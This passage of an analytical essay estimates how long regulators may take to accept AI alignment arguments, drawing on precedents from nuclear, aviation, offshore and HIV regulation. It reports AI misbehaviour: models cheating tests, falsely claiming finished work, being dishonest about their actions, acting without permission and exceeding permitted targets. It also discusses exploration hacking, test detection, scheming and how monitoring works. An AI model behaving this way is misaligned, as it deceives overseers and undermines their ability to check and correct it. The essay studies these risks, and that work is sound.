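The review's more useful figures come from several studies that measured the time from the publication of research to its appearance in a clinical guideline, which is roughly the interval from demonstration to recognition. One found an average of 13 years for heart disease and nine for mental health. Another, covering British guidelines on various subjects, found a median of about eight years and a maximum of 49. The 11-year median for safety methods falls within this range, but the resemblance is weak support for either figure because the medical studies also leave out failures. Research that never reached a guideline has no interval to measure.

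### Movable dates and missing failures

The median of 11 years depends heavily on which dates one chooses. Lead times are shortest if PRA starts with the improved study of 1990, offshore safety cases start with British onshore chemical sites, and viral load counts as recognized when the advisory committee supported it in 1997. They are longest if proof starts with Airbus's experimental results and offshore safety cases start with the first nuclear safety cases.

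| Choice of dates | PRA | Proof | Offshore | CD4 count | Viral load | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 5 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| As in the first table | 20 | 11 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Longest | 20 | 14 | 27 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

The median rises from five years to 14 even though all the dates are correct. Even earlier starting points are possible. In a lecture, Apostolakis (2005) began his list of PRA milestones with a 1967 paper by Farmer. Counting from that paper would give PRA a lead time of 28 years, although a paper is not a demonstration on a full plant.

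A more serious weakness is that these cases are known largely because the methods became important. Regulators issue no policy statement about an idea they ignore, and historians seldom write about it. GE's attempt to calculate reactor risks at Hanford in 1953 is a partial exception, but historians describe it mainly as a forerunner of PRA, and few people would have heard of either if PRA had also failed.

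Suppose that engineers in the same industries had demonstrated four other methods that regulators never recognised. The median for all nine would be the fifth value in order:

5, 6, 11, 11, **20**, never, never, never, never

Leaving out the four failures lowers the median time to acceptance from 20 years to 11. If six of the 11 methods had failed, there would be no finite median, because more than half would never have won acceptance.

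Leaving out unfinished cases has a similar effect. A method demonstrated in 2016 can have a completed lead time in 2026 only if it took 10 years or less. A slower one has not been accepted yet, so it is left out of the calculation. Adding the unfinished and failed cases from the first table, MRD and premature heartbeats, happens to leave the median at 11 years, because the middle of the list contains two values of 11. But the table includes only the better-known cases.

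An FDA programme for "qualifying" biomarkers shows how common unfinished cases can be. A biomarker is a measurable sign of disease or of a drug's effects. Once the FDA qualifies one, any company can rely on it for a stated purpose, which is close to recognition. In *Hurry Up and Wait*, Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025) counted 61 projects that the FDA had accepted into the programme by July 2025. Of these, the agency had qualified eight, 30 were still at the first of three stages, and researchers or the agency had withdrawn four.

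Surrogate endpoints did worst. Only five of the 61 projects involved one, and the FDA had qualified none of them. Researchers took a median of 47 months to prepare the detailed plan for a surrogate, compared with 32 months across all projects. The FDA then qualified three more biomarkers in the last two months of 2025. As Pink Sheet reports, they included the programme's first surrogate endpoint, bone density, which the FDA qualified almost a year late as a substitute for counting fractures in trials of osteoporosis drugs.

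That makes 11 qualified biomarkers, or 18 per cent of the 61 projects. Someone who studied only those 11 could calculate a median time to qualification, but it would say little about a typical project, since most have not finished and some never will. (Even this calculation is impossible at the moment, because the FDA's database gives only the final date for the biomarkers in Collins's count that qualified.)

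The comparison probably overstates the failure rate for surrogates in general. Many of the projects are still in preparation, and companies more often win acceptance for a biomarker through the approval of a particular drug, as happened with MRD. The programme also lacks its own funding, so a project may stall for lack of money even if its measurement is good. Still, the first table shows five completed acceptances of safety methods and only one clear failure, and the FDA's experience suggests that methods fail much more often than that.

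## Where alignment arguments stand in 2026

Alignment arguments are at an earlier stage than almost every method in that comparison. No regulator seems to have based a decision on one. AI companies have begun using them in their own decisions, and in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for four outside groups to check some of its evidence.

| Milestone | Position in November 2026 | Nearest event so far |
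|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Debatable | Anthropic's risk reports on its own models, since 2025 |
| First use | Open | Training and release decisions inside companies |
| Recognition | Open | Rules that name the danger, but not what would rule it out |
| Quality standard | Open | A standards body that three companies plan for 2027 |
| Requirement | Open | OpenAI's internal process for training runs |

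### The decline of inability arguments

The simplest safety argument, that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, no longer works in cyber security for the strongest models. On 1 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber security under its safety framework, the first of its models to reach that level.

OpenAI now has to show that Astra either would not attack computer systems or could not get away with it. The second option relies on monitoring. According to Help Net Security, automated monitors inspect the model's activity as it works and pass possible violations to human teams, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored work needs.

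Inability arguments have also weakened for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with making known weapons of this kind. When Anthropic (2026) assessed Claude Opus 4.8 in May, it concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low given our current mitigations". It would not need to mention mitigations if it could show that the model was incapable of helping. But an alignment argument is less useful here, because the main danger is someone deliberately misusing the model. Good evidence that a model never pursues aims of its own would not rule out a terrorist tricking it into helping.

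### The debate sketch

To make an alignment argument, a developer has to show that training produced the intended behaviour, that tests would have revealed a failure, and that the behaviour will continue in deployment. The most detailed published attempt is the 2025 sketch by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute.

In the imagined scenario, an AI agent does research for an AI company and might sabotage that work, for example by faking data. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours and receive something like a research paper. They then reset the datacentre.

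The agent is somewhat better at research than people, so people cannot reliably judge its papers. The developer therefore trains it through debate. One copy of the model defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Suppose the first copy answers that a new method halves the cost of training. The second gives a low probability that the comparison was fair, and the debate then narrows to whether two experiments used the same data, which a person can check. The rewards are meant to make honesty the best strategy for both copies.

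The safety case then depends on four claims:

1. Training has made the system good at debate, to the point where neither copy could do much better by changing how it plays.
2. A system this good at debate gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small in use, because the developer keeps training the system on its real work.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

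Under the fourth claim, the developer does not have to prove that the system is perfect. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being bad. The chance of sabotage per run is about one in nine million if sabotage requires ten bad actions, but 8 per cent if it requires only three.

Errors may also have a common cause, as they did with the two reactor pumps. If the agent behaved perfectly in 99 runs and then took 100 bad actions in the 100th, its average error rate would still be one in 1,000, but it could sabotage one run in every 100. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about any remaining errors. They rely on frequent retraining and datacentre resets to stop the agent from coordinating those errors, but concede that it might interfere with the resets.

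Several other steps have little or no evidence behind them. The largest gap is "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training never rewards it. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Training would then appear to have finished while the model was still withholding that counterargument. Buhl and colleagues suggest ways to detect this but do not know how to rule it out.

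Debaters might also win with an argument that contains a flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. The researchers hope that a newer form of debate avoids this problem, but it works only if small changes in the estimated probabilities leave the final answer the same. They leave the space for evidence on this point blank. (If the condition fails, the procedure gives no answer, which is safe but not much use.)

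The human judges are another weak point. Their random mistakes should average out over many debates, but biases they share will not, and training could teach the agent to exploit those biases. In the experiments so far, debate has helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not when that information advantage was small or absent.

The sketch relies mainly on theory about training, so it gives less support to the premise about tests. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining it with other evidence, such as experiments that try to elicit misbehaviour and studies of a model's internal workings. They think several independent arguments might make a decent case even if each has flaws. This is reasonable, but a model able to detect when it was being tested could undermine several of the arguments at once.

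Even a completed version would cover only settings where a few errors do little damage. Buhl and colleagues expect the most dangerous systems to fall outside these settings, but they hope more limited systems could help with the research needed to make the most dangerous ones safe.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has relied more on evidence about real models. In 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would misbehave of its own accord. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and broadly agreed with its conclusion. Anthropic then committed to further reports on "all future frontier models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" (Claude Opus 4.6 system card, 2026).

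The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 (2026) concludes that the risk of the model's own actions contributing significantly to a catastrophe is "very low but not negligible". It leaves out harm that depends mainly on people misusing the model.

This report is probably the closest thing to a demonstration of an alignment argument, since it concerns a real model that people were using. But it also covers the monitoring of Anthropic's coding tool and the security of the model's weights. It is therefore partly a control argument, and nobody can say how strong the alignment part would be alone. The demonstration could be dated to 2025 if mixed arguments count, but otherwise there hasn't been one.

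Anthropic gave similar ratings to its later models. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), published in June, rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The July card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) bases its conclusion partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had already rated very low. Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and had no new alignment properties that concerned the company.

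Comparisons like this support inability arguments better than alignment arguments. If a strong model cannot build a weapon, a weaker one presumably cannot either, but the weaker model may still be more likely to deceive people. The comparison can support an alignment argument only if the developer also has good evidence about the new model's behaviour. Anthropic tests each model's behaviour, so the strength of such an argument depends heavily on how good those tests are.

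*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique published on the forum LessWrong, questions whether some of those tests measure what Anthropic says they do. It points out that a model may recognise when it is being tested. AI models very similar to the one being tested also judge the results, so they might all miss the same problem. The critique argues that the system card is in places more reassuring than the evidence allows, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. This modest criticism seems right, because the test scores are in effect surrogate endpoints, and no trial has yet compared them with how the models behave when they believe they are unobserved.

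In *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the true risk is rising because capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques. He also argues that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against this.

### OpenAI's decisions on training and release

OpenAI has made at least two decisions that depended partly on alignment evidence. On 28 August it restarted a training run it had held back to gather more of this evidence. The company decided what evidence to collect and when it had enough.

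In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. She said the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor. It was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A newer model can therefore be less aligned than an older one, which is another reason to be careful about carrying ratings over from one model to the next.

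Alignment test results are better grounds for rejecting a model than for approving one. If a model lies to its users in a test, the developer knows that it sometimes lies. If it tells the truth, it may be honest, or it may be telling the truth only because it detected the test.

At the end of September, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety documentation in frontier training and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. Bu Shuqing (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, describes the planned reviews. After the training team writes its safety case, a member of another team writes a "dissent report" that looks for flaws in the case and estimates the risk separately. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. The Indian Express notes in *How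 OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the later use of a model.

OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But it wrote that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It therefore keeps models in isolated environments without live internet access during training, and gives alignment more weight once people start using the models. OpenAI has thus accepted alignment evidence as one of several reasons to proceed, but not as sufficient on its own.

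A dissent report is useful only if employees feel free to dissent, and outsiders cannot easily judge whether they do. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (2026), that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. According to Financial Express in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI replied that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

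Outside assessors may help with this problem. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and examine four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). In plainer words, they are:

- Training did not reward the models for undermining the company's safeguards.
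- Demanding tests do not get the models to try it.
- The models have not tried it while employees were using them.
- If a model did plan such a thing, its reasoning would give it away.

These claims come close to the premises of a full alignment argument, and Apollo will publish two reports on them. OpenAI can remove confidential details from the reports, but it can't remove material simply because it is unfavourable. The published terms don't give Apollo the power to stop a release. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors, but he points out that they get less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he pledged to treat outside evaluators much like employees.

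### Criticism from assurance specialists

Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers at York, criticise AI safety cases for starting too late. They think many contain little more than the claim that the developer tested a system and found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, not merely because test aircraft don't crash.

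The debate sketch largely avoids this objection because it begins with how the developer trains the system. OpenAI's guidelines also start with training, but they cover only that stage, which raises another of the York group's objections. Feakins and colleagues oppose separate safety cases for separate stages because early development decisions affect later risks. OpenAI does require a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, which partly answers the objection if reviewers consider the model's whole history.

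The York group's most serious complaint may be that AI developers have no industry standards from which to derive their safety requirements. They cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo in which a training method cut the rate of "scheming", or covertly working against the developer, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent in tests. This is a large improvement, but there is no agreed standard for judging whether 1 per cent is acceptable, or for which uses. A carmaker could look for a comparable target in an international standard.

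OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. This difficulty explains why the evidence for AI is weaker, but it is not a reason to accept that evidence as sufficient.

Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to search for defeaters, or doubts about the argument, has had more effect. The diagrams in the debate sketch show defeaters in red. One is that training might settle on a mediocre strategy and never find the best one. Buhl and colleagues say they have no good evidence against it. OpenAI's dissent report has a similar purpose. Officials signed off the Nimrod's safety case despite its open hazards, whereas Buhl and colleagues concluded from their own open defeaters that developers cannot yet rely on the argument.

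### Who could give recognition

The European Union's AI Office has the strongest powers of any body that might accept alignment arguments. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists loss of control among the risks they must assess and misalignment with human intent as a possible source of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets EU and Californian rules, also covers risks from models "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

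The Code therefore gives alignment evidence an obvious place in a company's risk assessment. But it leaves the company to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, and does not specify what an adequate alignment argument would contain. The AI Office could do so through guidance, or by publishing its reasons for accepting or rejecting an assessment. Either would come much closer to recognition in the sense used for the older industries.

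The EU's experience with another part of the AI Act suggests this could take a while. The Act also imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and the EU set dates for these duties before standards bodies had worked out how companies should meet them. The standards were late, and a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties do not concern alignment, but the delay shows, as Britain's offshore rules did, that a legal deadline does not by itself produce a usable technical standard.

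The US state of Illinois will require audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. How much these audits help alignment arguments gain regulatory recognition will depend on what the auditors assess. Like the railway auditors Cullen heard about, they might confirm that a company held all its promised reviews without judging whether its model was aligned.

The voluntary White House accord doesn't specify what its auditors should test. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord, so Apollo's four claims may give later auditors a model to follow. OpenAI has also called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation, in *The AI policy window is open* (2026) by Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. Such a law could establish which models need a safety argument without settling which arguments are good enough.

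Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may try to answer that question themselves. They plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could produce a quality standard before any regulator recognises alignment arguments, as happened with formal proof. But the Airbus engineers who helped write the formal proof standard worked alongside aviation regulators, and the AI companies have not yet shown who would fill the regulators' role in writing theirs.

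## Estimating the lead time for alignment arguments

There seems to be no published estimate of how long regulators will take to accept alignment arguments. A rough estimate starts with an assumed date for the first full demonstration, adds the lead time from a precedent in another industry, and allows for any work that AI might speed up. Five completed lead times are too few for a reliable forecast, so the dates below are only scenarios. A reader who disagrees with an assumption can change it and recalculate the dates.

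### Choosing a start date

The earliest defensible start date is probably 2027. The 2025 debate sketch is hypothetical, and Anthropic's risk reports are only partly alignment arguments.

Apollo Research's two reports on OpenAI's models, which will probably appear in 2027, could improve on this. If Apollo finds good evidence that the models do not try to undermine OpenAI's safeguards, the company could publish an alignment argument for a system that people are using.

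Even 2027 may be optimistic. The AI Security Institute (2026) discussed the limits of current safety techniques in a letter of 29 November 2026 to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's view that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". An argument about one of today's models would still count as a demonstration, but a regulator might not want to base a general policy on a method that could soon stop working.

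| Demonstration | Fast: 5 years, as for CD4 counts | Middle: 11 years, as for formal proof | Slow: 20 years, as for PRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, if Anthropic's mixed arguments count | 2030 | 2036 | 2045 |
| 2027 | 2032 | 2038 | 2047 |
| 2030 | 2035 | 2041 | 2050 |

A three-year delay in the demonstration delays every recognition date by three years. The choice of precedent matters much more, since it can move the date by 15 years.

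The middle and slow dates seem more likely than the fast one, at least without help from AI. HIV trials could test a surrogate within a few years, but nobody can run a similar trial on AI catastrophes. PRA had the same difficulty with reactor accidents. AI regulators may soon be as desperate for a usable method as HIV patients were for drugs, which could speed acceptance. All three dates assume that regulators will eventually accept alignment arguments, but they may never do so.

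### Developers, evaluators and regulators

Other people will probably accept alignment arguments sooner than regulators do. The estimates below start from a demonstration in 2027.

| Who accepts the argument | Position in late 2026 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own decision-makers | They treat alignment evidence as one reason among several | 2027–2030, as the main reason for a decision |
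| Outside evaluators | METR broadly agreed with a mixed argument in 2025 | 2027–2032 |
| A regulator, in one decision | No known case | 2031–2036 |
| A regulator, as general policy | No known case | 2032–2047 |

The first estimate is mostly judgement, because few records show when companies came to trust a method internally. Airbus was using formal proof in its own engineering four years before it got certification credit for doing so. An AI developer can likewise act on an alignment argument as soon as its leaders are persuaded.

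A single outside evaluator could endorse an argument within months of seeing it. Evaluators as a group would need longer because they would have to agree on what a good argument looks like. Experts took about five years to write the conditions for formal proof in aviation, which gives the later date of 2032.

The estimated time from demonstration to a regulator's first decision is four to nine years. In the earlier comparison, six methods have dates for both steps, and four of them took either four or nine years.

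### What AI could speed up

Suppose a share r of the lead time T is research, and AI makes that research s times faster. If everything else takes as long as before, then:

new lead time = T(1 − r + r/s)

Take a lead time of 20 years, half of it research that AI speeds up tenfold. Ten years of research shrink to one, and the other ten years remain:

20 × (1 − 0.5 + 0.5/10) = 11 years

With the same r and s, the middle lead time falls from 11 years to about six, and the fast one from five years to just under three. A demonstration in 2027 would then lead to recognition in about 2030 in the fast case, 2033 in the middle case and 2038 in the slow case.

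The result depends heavily on r. The table shows how many years remain from an original 20.

| Share of the time that is research | Research 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17.5 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
| 50% | 15 | 11 | 10.1 |
| 75% | 12.5 | 6.5 | 5.2 |

Making research 100 times faster instead of ten times faster saves little additional time, because at ten times the other steps already take up most of the total. Even infinitely fast research would leave the T(1 − r) years that those steps take.

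The precedents suggest very different values for r. Researchers spent much of the first 15 years after the Reactor Safety Study improving PRA, so r might have been as high as 75 per cent. For formal proof, the first three of the 11 years came before the committee work. If only those three were research, doing the research ten times faster would have cut the total to 8.3 years.

The formula also leaves out the extra time reviewers may need if AI produces far more research for them to check. If the non-research steps in the 20-year example took 50% longer, they would take 15 years instead of ten. With one year of research, the total would be 16 years instead of 11.

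### Automated alignment research

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raised the question of whether AI models can help alignment research as much as they are helping developers build the next models. Some recent results are encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, making claims a source does not support, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

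Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes, see its scores on several public tests and try again. The researchers hid one more test from the agents to check whether a method had changed the model's behaviour more generally. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's other abilities.

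For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents could practise on only one public test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea for each. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, and the study paid its human participants $150.

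Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was not quite fair. The people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it. The researchers also caught and excluded cheating, such as secretly using test data, in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs. The monitor that approved the agents' code was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed some of the same things the agents missed.

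Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes another project in which agents outperformed people at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Both projects are good evidence that AI can speed up alignment research when a score shows whether an idea worked. They don't give a value for s, because neither measured how much sooner a complete alignment argument would be ready.

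No score shows whether an alignment argument is good enough. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could therefore produce safety assessments that are convincing but badly wrong, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. It identifies two especially difficult tasks: judging what a test result implies about behaviour in situations too dangerous to try, and combining many results that might all be wrong for the same reason.

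Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10 per cent. The reactor pumps had the same common-cause problem, and it is probably worse here because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model.

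Human review may not catch the errors. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the mistakes that survive tend to be ones people do not notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no one would think to look for. In one of Bowkis and colleagues' examples, an agent puts the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which reveals the test to the model being examined.

Current models already overstate their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but they would have fewer chances to do so in harder research.

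One possible remedy is to train agents on problems with known answers and hope that their judgement carries over to problems without them. A developer would need a way to check this. Another possible remedy is to break a difficult judgement into pieces that people can assess, as in debate. Existing methods of this kind have no good way to combine the assessments when the evidence is correlated.

Bowkis and colleagues mostly argue rather than measure, so it is unclear how often these failures would occur. They also write about systems much more capable than today's. Still, their argument suggests that r = 0.5 may be too high for alignment arguments, because only research that people can check reliably belongs in the accelerated share.

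### Steps that resist speeding up

AI developers can gather operating experience much faster than reactor operators. By the 3/n bound, three million tasks without a serious failure support 95 per cent confidence that the serious failure rate is below one in a million. A popular model might complete that many tasks quickly. But the result holds only for that version of the model and for similar tasks, and most users never give a model a chance to do great harm.

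Testing cannot fully replace this experience. When Anthropic investigated its models' cyber security incidents, it found that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It added tests for the same behaviour only after the incidents, including a faulty hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without going outside the permitted targets. These tests should help with similar cases in future.

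Regulators will also need people who can review the evidence. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, as saying that the speed of the technology compared with institutions such as governments keeps her up at night. AI could help regulators by summarising papers or looking for errors. But a regulator that accepted an AI's verdict it could not check would be relying on a deference argument, and would first need good evidence about the AI reviewer.

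Lawmaking depends on votes and consultations, which AI can do little to speed up. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes a proposed British regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims and block deployment. Parliament has yet to create the regulator, which would then still have to hire reviewers and write guidance.

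Several bipartisan proposals in the United States for audits and pre-deployment evaluations have not become law (Tam, *United States*). Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin expects an override to be difficult unless Congress weakens the rules considerably.

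International guidance might come sooner than national law. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027. If the standards explain how to judge alignment evidence, they could provide a quality standard several years before any regulator recognises the method.

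### How far AI could advance in the meantime

According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the doubling time had fallen to under five months with newer models, and the strongest models released since then are improving even faster.

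A hundredfold increase in the length of cyber tasks takes about 6.6 doublings, which is 2.8 years at five months per doubling and 4.4 years at eight. Both are shorter than the fast lead time of five years. In 11 years, even the slower rate would produce 16.5 doublings, an increase of more than 90,000 times. The trend can't be relied on for that long, and the length of cyber tasks is only one measure of progress. But a regulator that starts assessing a method now could easily be dealing with very different systems by the time it finishes.

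The date when regulators will need alignment arguments is much less certain. Wiblin says the next two years may be the most important ever for AI, which suggests a fast scenario in which regulators need these arguments by 2028. The AI Security Institute's letter also warns that AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement have "come a lot closer in recent months", though it calls its broader view of the danger highly uncertain. In a slow scenario, progress falls well below the recent trend and regulators need the arguments in 2045.

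Subtracting a lead time from the date of need gives the latest year for a demonstration.

| Regulators need the argument by | Fast: 5 years | Middle: 11 years | Slow: 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2023 | 2017 | 2008 |
| 2035 | 2030 | 2024 | 2015 |
| 2045 | 2040 | 2034 | 2025 |

If alignment arguments are needed in 2028, it is already too late under every precedent. Even with the tenfold research speed-up, the fast lead time would have required a demonstration in about 2025. Regulators would have to rely on control arguments, restrict the most dangerous systems or accept alignment evidence provisionally. If the arguments are needed in 2035, a demonstration in 2027 would be early enough for the fast lead time but three years too late for the middle one. The speed-up would cut the middle lead time to six years, which is short enough, but the slow one would still be too long at 11 years.

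AI assistance could also bring the date of need closer. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers who build more capable models usually have clear measurements, but alignment researchers often do not. Automated research may therefore help developers improve AI more than it helps them show that the AI is safe. If automated research shortened the lead time by five years but brought the date of need forward by six, regulators would have one year less to spare.

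### Objections to the comparison

Safety engineering may be a poor model for systems that act against the people overseeing them. A capable AI system might find and exploit gaps in its own risk assessment, which a reactor cannot do. Engineers also understand most of an airliner's parts individually, while an AI model is more like a single part that nobody understands well.

The possibility of deliberate deception is a good reason not to copy the older methods of showing safety. It is a weaker reason not to use their lead times, which depend partly on how regulators hire experts, settle disputes and write rules. It would probably lengthen those times, because a good operating record is reassuring for a pump, but a model waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm would have a good record too. It also makes it more likely that alignment arguments never win acceptance, since regulators might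 reasonably conclude that no available evidence is good enough.

The older technologies also changed more slowly than AI. The NRC could spend 20 years on PRA because many of the same reactors were still running at the end. AI developers release new models every few months, so an argument about one model may be out of date before a regulator finishes reviewing it.

However, regulators recognize a method, which can outlast any particular model. Chen and colleagues' training methods still worked on larger models, which is a modest sign that this is possible. Similarly, viral load remained useful for judging HIV drugs even as new ones arrived. The greater danger is that a method works for several generations of models and then fails without warning on a more capable one. A regulator could limit its approval to models up to a certain capability, but it would need new evidence each time a developer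 exceeded the limit. The British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also concludes that regulation must become more flexible to keep up.

AI has no long-established regulator, and a government setting up a new one would probably lose at least as much time as it saved. The new regulator would have no old rules to work around, whereas the NRC took years to fit PRA around its deterministic rules. But it would also have no experienced reviewers, and no past decisions that developers could use to judge what to expect. After Piper Alpha, the British government could give offshore safety to an existing regulator that already knew how to read safety reports.

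An emergency could shorten the lead time. California's governor ordered a review of the state's AI laws in September 2026 and published recommendations on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations include independent checks throughout training and deployment, and state power to shut down a dangerous model immediately. Wiblin also sees signs that large majorities in Congress might support "kill switches" and compulsory incident reports.

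These examples suggest that governments can quickly get the power to stop AI systems. Deciding when a system is safe enough to continue is harder, and emergency legislation would not provide the evidence needed to decide. A disaster might even slow acceptance of alignment arguments. Three Mile Island discredited PRA's rival, but if an AI system caused a disaster after its developer had published an alignment argument for it, regulators would probably trust such arguments less and demand stronger confinement.

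Finally, regulatory acceptance may matter less if developers already act on the evidence. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern. For likely violations of critical security limits, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which is faster than any regulator is likely to react. Under the company's training guidelines, as Bu describes them, discovering a problem that could invalidate a safety case must trigger a plan to pause all affected training.

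For the next few years, then, developers' decisions probably matter more to safety than formal recognition does. But a company has commercial reasons to accept its own argument, and its rules do not bind its competitors. The Society for Computers & Law notes that developers told British MPs they would not release unsafe models, but that each company applies its own safety thresholds and judges whether it has met them.
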